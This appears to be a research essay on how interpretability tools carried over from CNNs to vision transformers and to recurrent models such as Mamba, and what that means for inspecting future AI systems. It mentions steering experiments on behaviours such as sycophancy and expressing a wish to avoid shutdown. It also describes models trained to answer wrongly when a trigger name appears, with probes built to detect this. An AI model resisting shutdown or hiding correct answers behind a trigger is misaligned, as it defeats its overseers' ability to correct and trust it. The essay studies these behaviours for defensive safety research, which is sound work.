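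Self-publishing also lacked the independent review that Distill had offered, as well as a neutral place for researchers from different institutions to publish together. A site run by Anthropic can invite outside comments, but readers will still see it as Anthropic's.

Few figures show how the field divided its time between images and language. None of the titles or summaries in Anthropic's list of articles up to March 2024 mentions images. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. The estimate isn't broken down by type of model, but by Anthropic's count about a third of the positions were in a group that published almost entirely on language models and toy networks. The nearest figure for the earlier CNN work is the roughly 300 members of the Circuits project's chat channel in 2020,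 which counts interested people rather than staff.

Working inside a company that trains models also gave the team a chance to influence how those models were designed. In 2024 the team started a small working group on architectures that would be easier to interpret, and the group's members would also work with the people training Anthropic's models. Layer normalization was one of the features that had made the team's work harder. The Distill group couldn't influence the design of the network it studied, because Google had finished it years earlier.

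### David Bau and network dissection

David Bau, the first author of *Network Dissection*, also moved from studying units in image networks to studying language models. By 2024 he and Samuel Marks, with others, had written *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Anthropic recommended to its readers. The team trained sparse autoencoders on a 70-million-parameter language model and traced which features affected its output. Human raters found the features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and the team reduced a bias in the model by removing features from a circuit.

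This is compatible with the group's 2017 result on random mixtures of channels, because a sparse autoencoder searches for useful mixtures rather than choosing them at random. The later paper used a newer tool to answer the same question about which parts are best to study.

Bau was never part of the Circuits group, so his move is a separate case from Olah's. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas also moved from image networks to language models. The change was common, but others may not have shared Olah's reasons for it.

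### What happened to the software

The CNN researchers had built good tools. Lucid generated images for individual units, and OpenAI Microscope stored the results for every important layer of eight or nine vision models (OpenAI gives both numbers in its launch post). Microscope cut the time to look up a unit from minutes to seconds, and gave each unit a web address so that other researchers could check claims about it. Six of the nine Circuits authors contributed to Microscope.

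Someone has to extend a collection like this each time a new network becomes popular. OpenAI wrote that visualizing a network systematically could take hundreds of hours on a graphics card. Ghiasi and colleagues' 2022 method for ViTs takes at most 90 seconds per picture, so all 36,864 MLP units of ViT-Base would take about 920 hours. That is more than a typical CNN takes, but a large company could easily afford it, so cost is a poor explanation for any lack of a Microscope for ViTs.

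Lucid also depended on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Researchers who used PyTorch, its main competitor, needed a separate version, Lucent, to apply the same methods.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to Microscope is Neuronpedia, where people can browse learned features and generate circuit graphs. Neuronpedia and OpenAI have released a viewer for sparse models. Some of Neuronpedia's newer graphs show why a feature attends from one position to another, which Anthropic's 2025 graphs did not show. In 2024, Sonia Joseph and others released Prisma, a toolkit for vision researchers studying transformers. A paper describing it followed in 2025.

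### Loss of people and loss of method

InceptionV1 helps separate the effect of the new architecture from that of the researchers' move to language models. The network didn't change when vision transformers arrived, and every tool that had worked on it still did, so the new architecture can't have broken the methods. The Circuits thread stopped anyway, even though there was more to find. Gorton later found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that the group had missed.

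| What stopped or slowed down | Role of the new architecture | Role of people leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit work on InceptionV1 | Could not have broken the tools | Probably the main cause |
| Reading grids of weights by position | Decisive, because ViTs have no such grids | None |
| Generating images for ViT units | Required a different layer and more control of fine patterns | Probably caused some of the delay |
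| Tracing circuits in ViTs | Made the work much harder | Left fewer experienced people to attempt it |

The third row is less certain than the first. The 2022 repair used the objective and most of the techniques from 2017, so people who knew Lucid well could probably have found it sooner. But this is untested, and they might have spent just as long on the wrong layers.

The two causes also overlap. In the same interview, Olah called the transition to transformers probably the most striking algorithmic improvement of recent years, and the large language models that drew him away from images were transformers. The architecture may have set vision interpretability back more by making language models urgent to study than by breaking vision tools. Vision researchers later benefited from the work on language models, which produced the sparse autoencoders and transcoders they now use on ViTs.

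## Measuring how long the rebuilding took

Some tools reached vision transformers almost at once, and others took more than five years. Dosovitskiy and colleagues posted the ViT preprint on 22 October 2020, and Chefer and colleagues posted their heatmap method on 17 December, eight weeks later. The first method for finding circuits in a ViT, defined as sets of connections between its heads and layers, dates from April 2026.

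Even for a single tool, the length of the delay depends on the starting date chosen, what counts as rebuilt, and whether the transformers process images or text.

The rebuilding time can be measured from an architecture's publication or from its wide adoption, which has no exact date. In October 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that transformers still had limited applications in vision. In December 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that ViTs were "quickly becoming the de-facto architecture". This section uses January 2022, roughly halfway between, as the adoption date for vision, though one could argue for almost any month in that period. For language, the measurement starts in June 2017, when *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues called it the standard for language in October 2020, so adoption came no later than that.

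"Rebuilt" can mean that a first version ran, that someone tested it properly, or that it works as well as the CNN tool did.

### The lags

The latest method in the table below comes from Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They treat a ViT as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each connection carries what one node adds to the residual stream to a later node that reads it. They run the network on a photograph and on a copy with the object painted out. Then they apply activation patching to one connection at a time, replacing its value with the one from the painted-out copy, and drop it if the score for the right class hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit.

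They call this the first edge-based circuit discovery in ViTs. That claim is narrow, since *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* had described circuits of sparse features seven months earlier. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, cites a 2023 tool for causal tracing in BLIP, a model that combines images and text.

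For language, *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) introduced a way to score how words interact inside BERT, a transformer that reads text.

| Milestone | Date | Time since publication of the architecture | Time since wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT heatmaps, Chefer and colleagues, preprint | 17 December 2020 | 8 weeks | came earlier |
| The same method, conference version | June 2021 | 8 months | came earlier |
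| Unit labels without pixel masks, CLIP-Dissect | 2022 | 14 to 26 months | up to 12 months |
| Generated images for ViT units, Ghiasi and colleagues | 13 December 2022 | 26 months | 11 months |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on CLIP's ViT, Joseph and colleagues | March 2025 | 53 months | 38 months |
| ViT circuits of sparse features, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | September 2025 | 59 months | 44 months |
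| ViT circuits of connections, Żukowska and colleagues | April 2026 | 66 months | 51 months |
| Attribution in a language transformer, *Self-Attention Attribution* | 23 April 2020 | 34 months | unclear |
| Circuits in language transformers, Elhage and colleagues | 22 December 2021 | 54 months | at least 14 months |

The time it took to rebuild heatmaps could as easily be counted as zero as eight weeks. Chefer and colleagues mention that others had already applied attention rollout to images, and the work they cite appears to be the ViT paper itself. Something similar happened in language, where Elhage and colleagues trace the study of attention patterns back to pictures by Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors. The count for heatmaps is eight weeks if the method must be tested and also handle different classes, and eight months if it runs to the conference version.

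Eight weeks is very little time to invent a method, test it and write it up, so Chefer's team probably started before the ViT preprint appeared. Transformers for text and for object detection already existed. The team also tested the method on text in the same paper, and the lag is 42 months if measured from the 2017 transformer paper. The method was equally difficult to develop either way, so the lag mostly reflects the choice of starting date.

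Ghiasi and colleagues cite their own 2021 work on generating images of whole classes from ViTs. If that counts as the first working version, the lag for generated images falls from 26 months to at most 14. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) also describes a technique for showing what ViT neurons and embeddings contain, and it was published two months before the larger study by Ghiasi and colleagues.

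By a stricter standard, unit labelling could have taken much longer to rebuild. CLIP-Dissect could run on a ViT from the start, but the layer-by-layer study of ViT units dates from 2025.

### One result in language, several lags

The 2021 framework for language models appeared four and a half years after the transformer. But Olah's group did not set out its approach to circuits until 10 March 2020, in *Zoom In*, 21 months before the framework. The gap is less than 11 months if measured from a finished piece of CNN work, *Curve Circuits*, which appeared on 30 January 2021.

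These shorter figures measure how quickly a group of researchers adapted its method to a new kind of network. They are a poor measure of how long transformers had lacked such a method. For someone who had to rely on language transformers in 2019, that period had begun in 2017.

The lag is also longer if "rebuilt" includes the MLP layers, which the 2021 framework left out. Anthropic published its sparse features for a one-layer language model in October 2023, 76 months after the transformer paper, and its attribution graphs in March 2025, 93 months after it.

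### Parity with the CNN tools

If a tool counts as rebuilt only once it works as well as it did on CNNs, no vision tool can yet be counted as rebuilt after almost six years. Heatmaps and circuits still work less well on ViTs than on CNNs. Generated images and unit labels lack the comparison needed to tell whether they work as well, and SAEs have no CNN-era version to compare with.

Chatzoudis and colleagues found that their transcoders imitate CLIP's middle MLP layers worst. In one ViT-B/32, the best version captured at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers but about 86% around layers 7 to 9, so checking only the last layer would miss the problem.

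The standard for comparison was also still changing. When the ViT preprint appeared in October 2020, the team studying InceptionV1 had not yet published its handmade curve detector, so vision researchers had no finished circuit method to transfer to transformers.

### How long the same tools took on CNNs

The tools took a long time to develop for CNNs too, so five and a half years is less slow than it sounds. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and made CNNs the leading design in computer vision, so the CNN figures below count the years from 2012 to the year of publication.

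| Tool | First CNN milestone used here | Years after AlexNet | Years after the ViT preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Gradient saliency, 2013 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Generated images for units throughout a network | *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Automatic unit labels | *Network Dissection*, 2017 | 5 | about 2 |
| Circuits | *Zoom In*, 2020 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gorton, 2024 | 12 | 4.4 |

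Every tool arrived sooner on ViTs than on CNNs, in a similar order, with heatmaps first and circuits much later. The comparison slightly favours CNNs because their figures are counted from AlexNet, when they became popular. CNNs had existed since the 1980s, so counting from their first publication would add more than 20 years to each figure.

ViT researchers deserve only some of the credit for this speed, though, because they could start from existing tools, most of which CNN researchers had to invent. The method of generating images, for example, developed gradually. Ghiasi and colleagues trace the idea from Erhan's work in 2009, before AlexNet, through pictures of whole classes and reconstructions of images from a network's activations, to the 2017 article on units and channels. By 2020, anyone could read that article and download its code. The two-year wait for this known method to be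 transferred to ViTs is therefore arguably less impressive than the five-year wait for it to be developed for CNNs.

SAEs allow a fairer comparison because researchers working on either architecture had to wait for the method to be invented. Language-model researchers showed in 2023 that it worked on transformers. Gorton applied it to InceptionV1 in 2024, and Joseph and colleagues published their study of CLIP's ViT in March 2025, after other people had already tried SAEs on the same encoder. Researchers had studied InceptionV1's units for years, yet they applied SAEs to it little or no earlier than to the ViT, so the wait is hard to blame on the ViT's attention mechanism.

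### Why some tools took so long

A long lag doesn't mean that a problem was hard for all that time. If nobody worked on it for four years and then someone solved it in one, the lag is five years, but the problem needed at most one. Several of the lags above are upper bounds of this kind:

- Ghiasi and colleagues say that nobody had previously explored direct visualization of ViT features. They also say that older methods had shown "less success" on ViTs, which suggests that somebody had tried, so this bound is less clear than it looks.
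- Chatzoudis and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use cross-layer transcoders on vision models.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders as unexplored in models that combine images and text.
- Elhage and colleagues knew of no project on transformers or language models comparable to the Circuits thread.

Much of the wait for the newest tools on vision transformers came before anyone had invented them for any network. The study of SAEs on CLIP appeared 53 months after the ViT preprint. Anthropic published its SAE results in October 2023, 36 months into that period, which leaves 17 months for the move to vision. The wait for cross-layer transcoders was 66 months. Anthropic described them in March 2025, 53 months after the preprint, and Chatzoudis and colleagues tested them on ViTs 13 months later, in April 2026. The best explanation for most of each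 delay is therefore that the method did not exist yet.

But vision researchers could have tried sparse coding, which dates from the 1990s, on ViTs before language researchers made it popular. Perhaps they didn't because so few people were working on the problem. None of the nine people who wrote the Circuits thread was on the teams led by Chefer, Ghiasi and Żukowska, which fits the idea that other people had to continue the Circuits group's work.

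The language case gives stronger evidence that staffing mattered. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, three and a half years after the transformer was introduced, and his new team published its framework a year later. The team's work at the new company therefore accounts for at most about 12 months of the 54-month lag. Some preparation may have come earlier, and the framework covered only tiny models, but most of the delay passed before this group turned to the problem full-time.

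Low demand is harder to measure. Heatmaps had obvious uses. Chefer and colleagues list several, including debugging models and checking them for unfairness, and other researchers were already using Grad-CAM to help train networks that outline objects. Circuits had no comparable everyday use, though Żukowska and colleagues have since shown that disabling the circuit behind a typographic attack helps protect CLIP from it. Demand probably helped heatmaps arrive first, but they were also the easiest tool to transfer, so we can't tell how much of their speed was due to demand.

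The remaining factor is the difficulty of the architecture, which mattered less for some tools than one might expect. A working fix for LRP appeared within weeks of the ViT. To generate images, Ghiasi and colleagues used a total variation penalty from a 2015 paper and random shifts from a 2020 one. Much of what they needed was therefore available by the end of 2020, the year the ViT appeared.

Some of the difficulty with circuits came from working with images and would have arisen with a CNN too. Researchers can often test a circuit in a language model by replacing one word with another. In a ViT, the evidence for an object is spread over many patches, so Żukowska and colleagues used an existing dataset of photographs from which another program had cut out the object and convincingly filled the hole.

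The size of the graph was easier to manage. Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input, which cut the number of possible connections in ViT-Base from about 11,600 to roughly 2,000. They also used Prisma, the toolkit for vision researchers, to adapt two faster methods from language models for comparison, and neither step required a new theory of how transformers work.

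Detailed circuits, though, do seem to be hard to find in transformers. Anthropic's group had experienced people, access to large models and a strong reason to succeed, yet it took 39 months to get from the 2021 framework to the attribution graphs of March 2025, and those graphs left out why each attention head attended where it did. A shortage of staff or interest can't easily explain the delay, although the work may have been harder on text than it would have been on images.

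## What the case can say about the next change of architecture

Safety researchers study the internals of AI models partly because behavioural tests can miss things. Most of their current methods target transformers, so another change of architecture could make some of them less useful. The move from CNNs to ViTs is one of the few past examples of such a change, and it can support either optimism or concern about the next one.

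The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. Developers will still be able to record a new network's activations and calculate its gradients.
2. General methods move to a new architecture quickly.
3. When a procedure stops working, the idea behind it survives and someone finds another way to carry it out.

If these hold, access to a model's internals should keep helping safety work whatever replaces the transformer. The argument for worry is that researchers had to rethink the most detailed work, on circuits, and that people deployed the new models while the tools lagged behind. On this view, after the next change, society could depend for a time on systems that nobody can inspect well.

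### How well the premises hold

The premise about access is true of ViTs, but less follows from it than it seems. A ViT's gradients are as easy to calculate as a CNN's, yet multiplying them by the inputs no longer gives credits that add up to the output, so people learned less from the same access.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models. These are transformers that replace an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Activation patching still runs on such a model, but changing the activations at one layer can alter which experts later layers use, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the rerouting.

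One version of the access argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network, just as an engineer can inspect every bit of a compiled program and still have little idea what it does. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's case that AI is easy to control rests partly on developers' ability to use gradients to adjust a network's weights directly. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose denied that the argument depends on future AI resembling a language model, as long as developers align it with this kind of "white-box optimization". The switch from CNNs to ViTs hardly tests that claim, because gradient descent trained ViTs successfully from the start, whether or not anyone could interpret them.

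The premise about speed holds if a method only has to run. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients ran on ViTs immediately, and a tested repair of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) took about eight weeks. But almost six years later, heatmaps of natural photographs still seem less faithful on ViTs than on CNNs. After the next change of architecture, reliable heatmaps will probably take much longer to arrive than methods that merely run.

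The case best supports the claim that ideas survive a change of architecture. Researchers still look for features, name them and trace circuits, though they have replaced most of their procedures for doing so. But an idea can survive for years without a working method. In 2020, knowing that a ViT probably contained circuits didn't help anyone inspect it.

The premise behind the worry about circuits is also true, since ViTs have no grids of weights to read by position. But some of the rethinking was needed even without the switch to transformers, because the old approach had missed some of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the network it was designed for.

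People deployed ViTs while the tools lagged, but they had done the same with CNNs, which dominated computer vision for eight years before *Zoom In* set out the circuits approach. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models do and what people understand about them the interpretability gap, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A change of architecture can add to this gap, but the gap can also arise without one.

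*Quick takes on AI is easy to control* raises the further worry that success in interpretability could cause the next change of architecture. According to the post, anyone who understood a model well would notice wasted or duplicated work in its design, which would push people towards more capable architectures. ViTs did not come about this way, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the design from language processing, not from studies of what CNNs had learned. But CNN researchers never understood a network well enough to test this worry.

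### What researchers have said

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, isn't too worried about methods that work on only one architecture. He thinks the biggest hurdle is understanding even one AI that produces language at about GPT-2's level or above. Nobody knows how to write such a program by hand, or how GPT-2 produces language. He therefore expects the first such AI to be much harder to understand than the second.

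This would make the CNN case largely irrelevant, which is consistent with Heimersheim's position, because he regards an image model such as InceptionV1 as a significant step down from a language model. The case gives him a little support, since each major tool arrived sooner on ViTs than it had on CNNs. But nobody had fully understood a CNN first, so the case can't show how much a complete understanding of one network would help with the next.

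People who replied to him gave different reasons for caring about generality. One saw it as a sign that a method is principled. Different architectures trained on the same data seem to learn somewhat similar algorithms, so a method that doesn't depend on the architecture may be more likely to find the algorithm rather than a quirk of how one network implements it.

The CNN case suggests that a method's ability to run on different architectures is a weak sign of how useful it will be. Gradient saliency can run on any differentiable network, but it gives noisy maps on ViTs. Cammarata and colleagues learned enough from reading 5 by 5 grids of weights to build a working curve detector by hand, even though that method depends completely on convolution.

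Another reply was that language models may not be the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, methods built closely around language models would give a weaker understanding of the systems that matter most, even if some of the work transferred. The history of vision tools can't settle this disagreement, which is about what people will build.

A third reply is that general methods are less necessary if people need only one interpretable model at each level of capability. They would still have to make a good enough case for using that model instead of its rivals. In vision, though, people switched to ViTs without waiting for interpretability tools, and nothing suggests that interpretability influenced their choice.

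Stephen Casper, who has also studied interpretability for safety, thinks a new architecture would be a problem but doesn't worry about it much, because some methods don't depend on the type of model and others have close analogs. His example is ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a language model. ROME was designed for transformers, but its two steps, tracing which activations cause an answer and making a simple edit to one weight matrix, are more general. Work by Sharma and colleagues supports his example. They used ROME to locate and edit facts in the model Mamba, which has no attention layers.

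Casper and Heimersheim also co-wrote a more cautious review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). It found that the vast majority of the research had covered only three families of models: CNNs for images, and two kinds of transformer for text. The review called it "a somewhat open question" how far the findings apply elsewhere. It also distinguished between transferring methods and transferring conclusions, since a method might work on a new architecture and show that the network does something quite different. Because most studies cover only transformers, researchers can't tell from them which findings are specific to transformers. The review suggests studying more families and looking for approaches that work on all of them.

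### Moving three methods to recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, provide the closest thing to a second test. A transformer can access every earlier token directly, whereas a recurrent network compresses them into a state of fixed size. Mamba and RWKV, two recent recurrent designs, perform about as well as transformers of the same size.

A single number in Mamba's state follows a rule of this form:

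h_t = a h_{t−1} + b x_t

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and the state starts at 0. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 give states of 4, 2 and 3. The inputs 0, 2 and 2 give states of 0, 2 and 3, so both sequences end in the same state. A real Mamba layer keeps thousands of such numbers and adjusts a and b to each token, but it still has to discard information that a transformer would keep.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV. A peer-reviewed version appeared in April 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

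They first tested contrastive activation addition, the steering method that averages the differences between activations for contrasting examples. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, refusal and expressing a wish to avoid shutdown. The fairest comparison was between a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a targeted answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. At around 7 billion parameters, steering had smaller effects on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, but RWKV responded more consistently.

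The team expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer because everything they remember passes through the compressed state. Adding a vector to the state did change behaviour, but combining this with ordinary steering helped only slightly. The reported effects are the largest found across all layers, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably get smaller effects.

Their second method, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. If h is the residual stream at that layer, the method learns a matrix A and a vector b, then applies the model's own final steps:

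prediction = LN(Ah + b) W_U

Here W_U turns the result into scores for the next token. An older version, the logit lens, leaves out A and b. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba, the earliest layers unexpectedly decoded to the input tokens. This happened because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write predictions out, not because it is recurrent.

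For the third method, the team trained models to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained linear probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested whether the probes could recover the right answer from the model's activations on hard "Bob" questions. They also built a detector that used the probes' outputs to distinguish "Alice" prompts from "Bob" prompts. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

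| Probe | Finding the right answer, Mamba | Finding the right answer, BTLM | Detecting "Bob", Mamba | Detecting "Bob", BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

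The probes did slightly better on Mamba and the detector did slightly worse. In the paper's summary, BTLM scores only 0.52 on one other probe, compared with 0.76 for Mamba. But its results on the 11 separate tasks average 0.71, so most of that gap looks like a copying error. Scores also varied widely between tasks, and on two of the 11 the probes were close to chance in both models.

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the methods largely work "out-of-the-box". That is fair, but all three methods were likely to transfer. They rely mainly on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have, and none of them explains how the network computes anything. The team acknowledges that it tested no circuit methods. Sharkey and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as a transfer from CNNs, although earlier work on probing ResNets helped inspire the tuned lens.

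### Circuits in Mamba

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The model read a passage that mentioned three friends and said that two of them gave a necklace to someone. It then had to name the third friend.

They blocked every layer from passing information about the names between tokens, then unblocked one layer at a time until the model answered correctly about 90% of the time. Layer 39 was always the first needed. They could make the model output a different name by replacing representations in that layer with averages.

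Layer 39 also contains a short convolution, which combines each token with the three before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested each of the four positions separately and found that the layer uses the convolution to move each name one token forward. The convolution partly restores the fixed weights for each relative position that disappeared with the move to ViTs. But they couldn't explain why the model moves the names, and they describe the circuit as only partly reverse-engineered.

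*Towards Universality* (2024) found an induction circuit in Mamba, which continues repeated sequences as transformers do. Altering the state in layer 17 had the largest effect. The mechanism is different because Mamba has to carry the information forward in its state, while a transformer's induction head looks back at the earlier token.

Researchers applied circuit tools to Mamba within about seven months of its publication in December 2023, compared with about five years for ViTs, although these Mamba studies each covered one simple task. The tools already existed, the data was still text, and researchers could reuse tasks that others had studied in transformers.

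Heatmaps needed repairs again for Mamba. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that LRP has trouble with Mamba's activation function, its changing state and the step that multiplies two streams of numbers. The paper also describes how to rewrite Mamba so that methods designed for attention can be applied to it. In the toy example, the final state is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 3, so 0.25, 0.5 and 1 act as attention weights on the three tokens.

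### Differences that limit the comparison

When the Circuits group moved from InceptionV1 to language models, the data, model size and the purpose of the work changed along with the architecture. The lags therefore overstate the damage a new architecture does by itself, which supports the hopeful argument. The quick transfer to Mamba, where the data stayed the same, also supports it. But the next change may involve more than architecture. Sharkey and colleagues expect future leading models to handle several kinds of data by default, which could bring back some of the difficulties the Circuits group faced.

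The CNN tools were also never the basis of a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claims that automatic labels for units did not change how people make vision systems safer. Its author had also never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, but admits that this part of the criticism is based on impressions. Sharkey and colleagues found that interpretability had produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in practice.

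This difference strengthens the argument for worrying. Nobody had to withdraw a vision system because its heatmaps stopped being faithful, so the case can't show how much harm such a failure would do. Standards would also have to be higher. A curious researcher may be satisfied that testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) runs on a ViT, but a company that used TCAV scores to justify releasing a model would first have to show that the scores were still accurate.

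Future architectures may stay closer to transformers than transformers did to CNNs, which would make today's interpretability tools more likely to carry over. Mamba keeps the residual stream, and mixture-of-experts models keep attention. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that hybrids of transformers and Mamba-like models have been more efficient and accurate than pure transformers. Mamba may also learn features similar to a transformer's, but the evidence is weak. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) call 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a transformer's. However, they chose the cutoff after seeing the data, had no random baseline, and found no pair of features with an overlap above 0.41 out of 1.

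A tool can fail even on a closely related architecture, as Grad-CAM did on one version of EfficientViT. Some candidates for the next architecture are less similar. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several steps, so methods that explain the choice of a single next token don't directly apply. *DLM-Scope* (2026) has already applied sparse autoencoders to these models, but Barez and colleagues say that a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models is still lacking.

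The last difference is that AI systems can now do some of the research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent designed its own experiments to work out what each part did, using about 14 tool calls per part. Its explanations looked competitive with the human experts', and some were more accurate. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", but the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples.

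This should speed up the next round of rebuilding, but the study gives little idea of how much. The agent received a list of the relevant parts instead of having to find them. A simpler system that saw one fixed set of results did about as well, so letting the agent design its own experiments added little. The model also seemed to remember at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues, but a new architecture would have no published answers to remember. All six circuits came from transformers, and an agent might describe a new architecture's parts in terms learned from transformers even where they don't fit. People would still have to check the agent's explanations, and Haklay and colleagues found that comparing them with earlier human work was unreliable.
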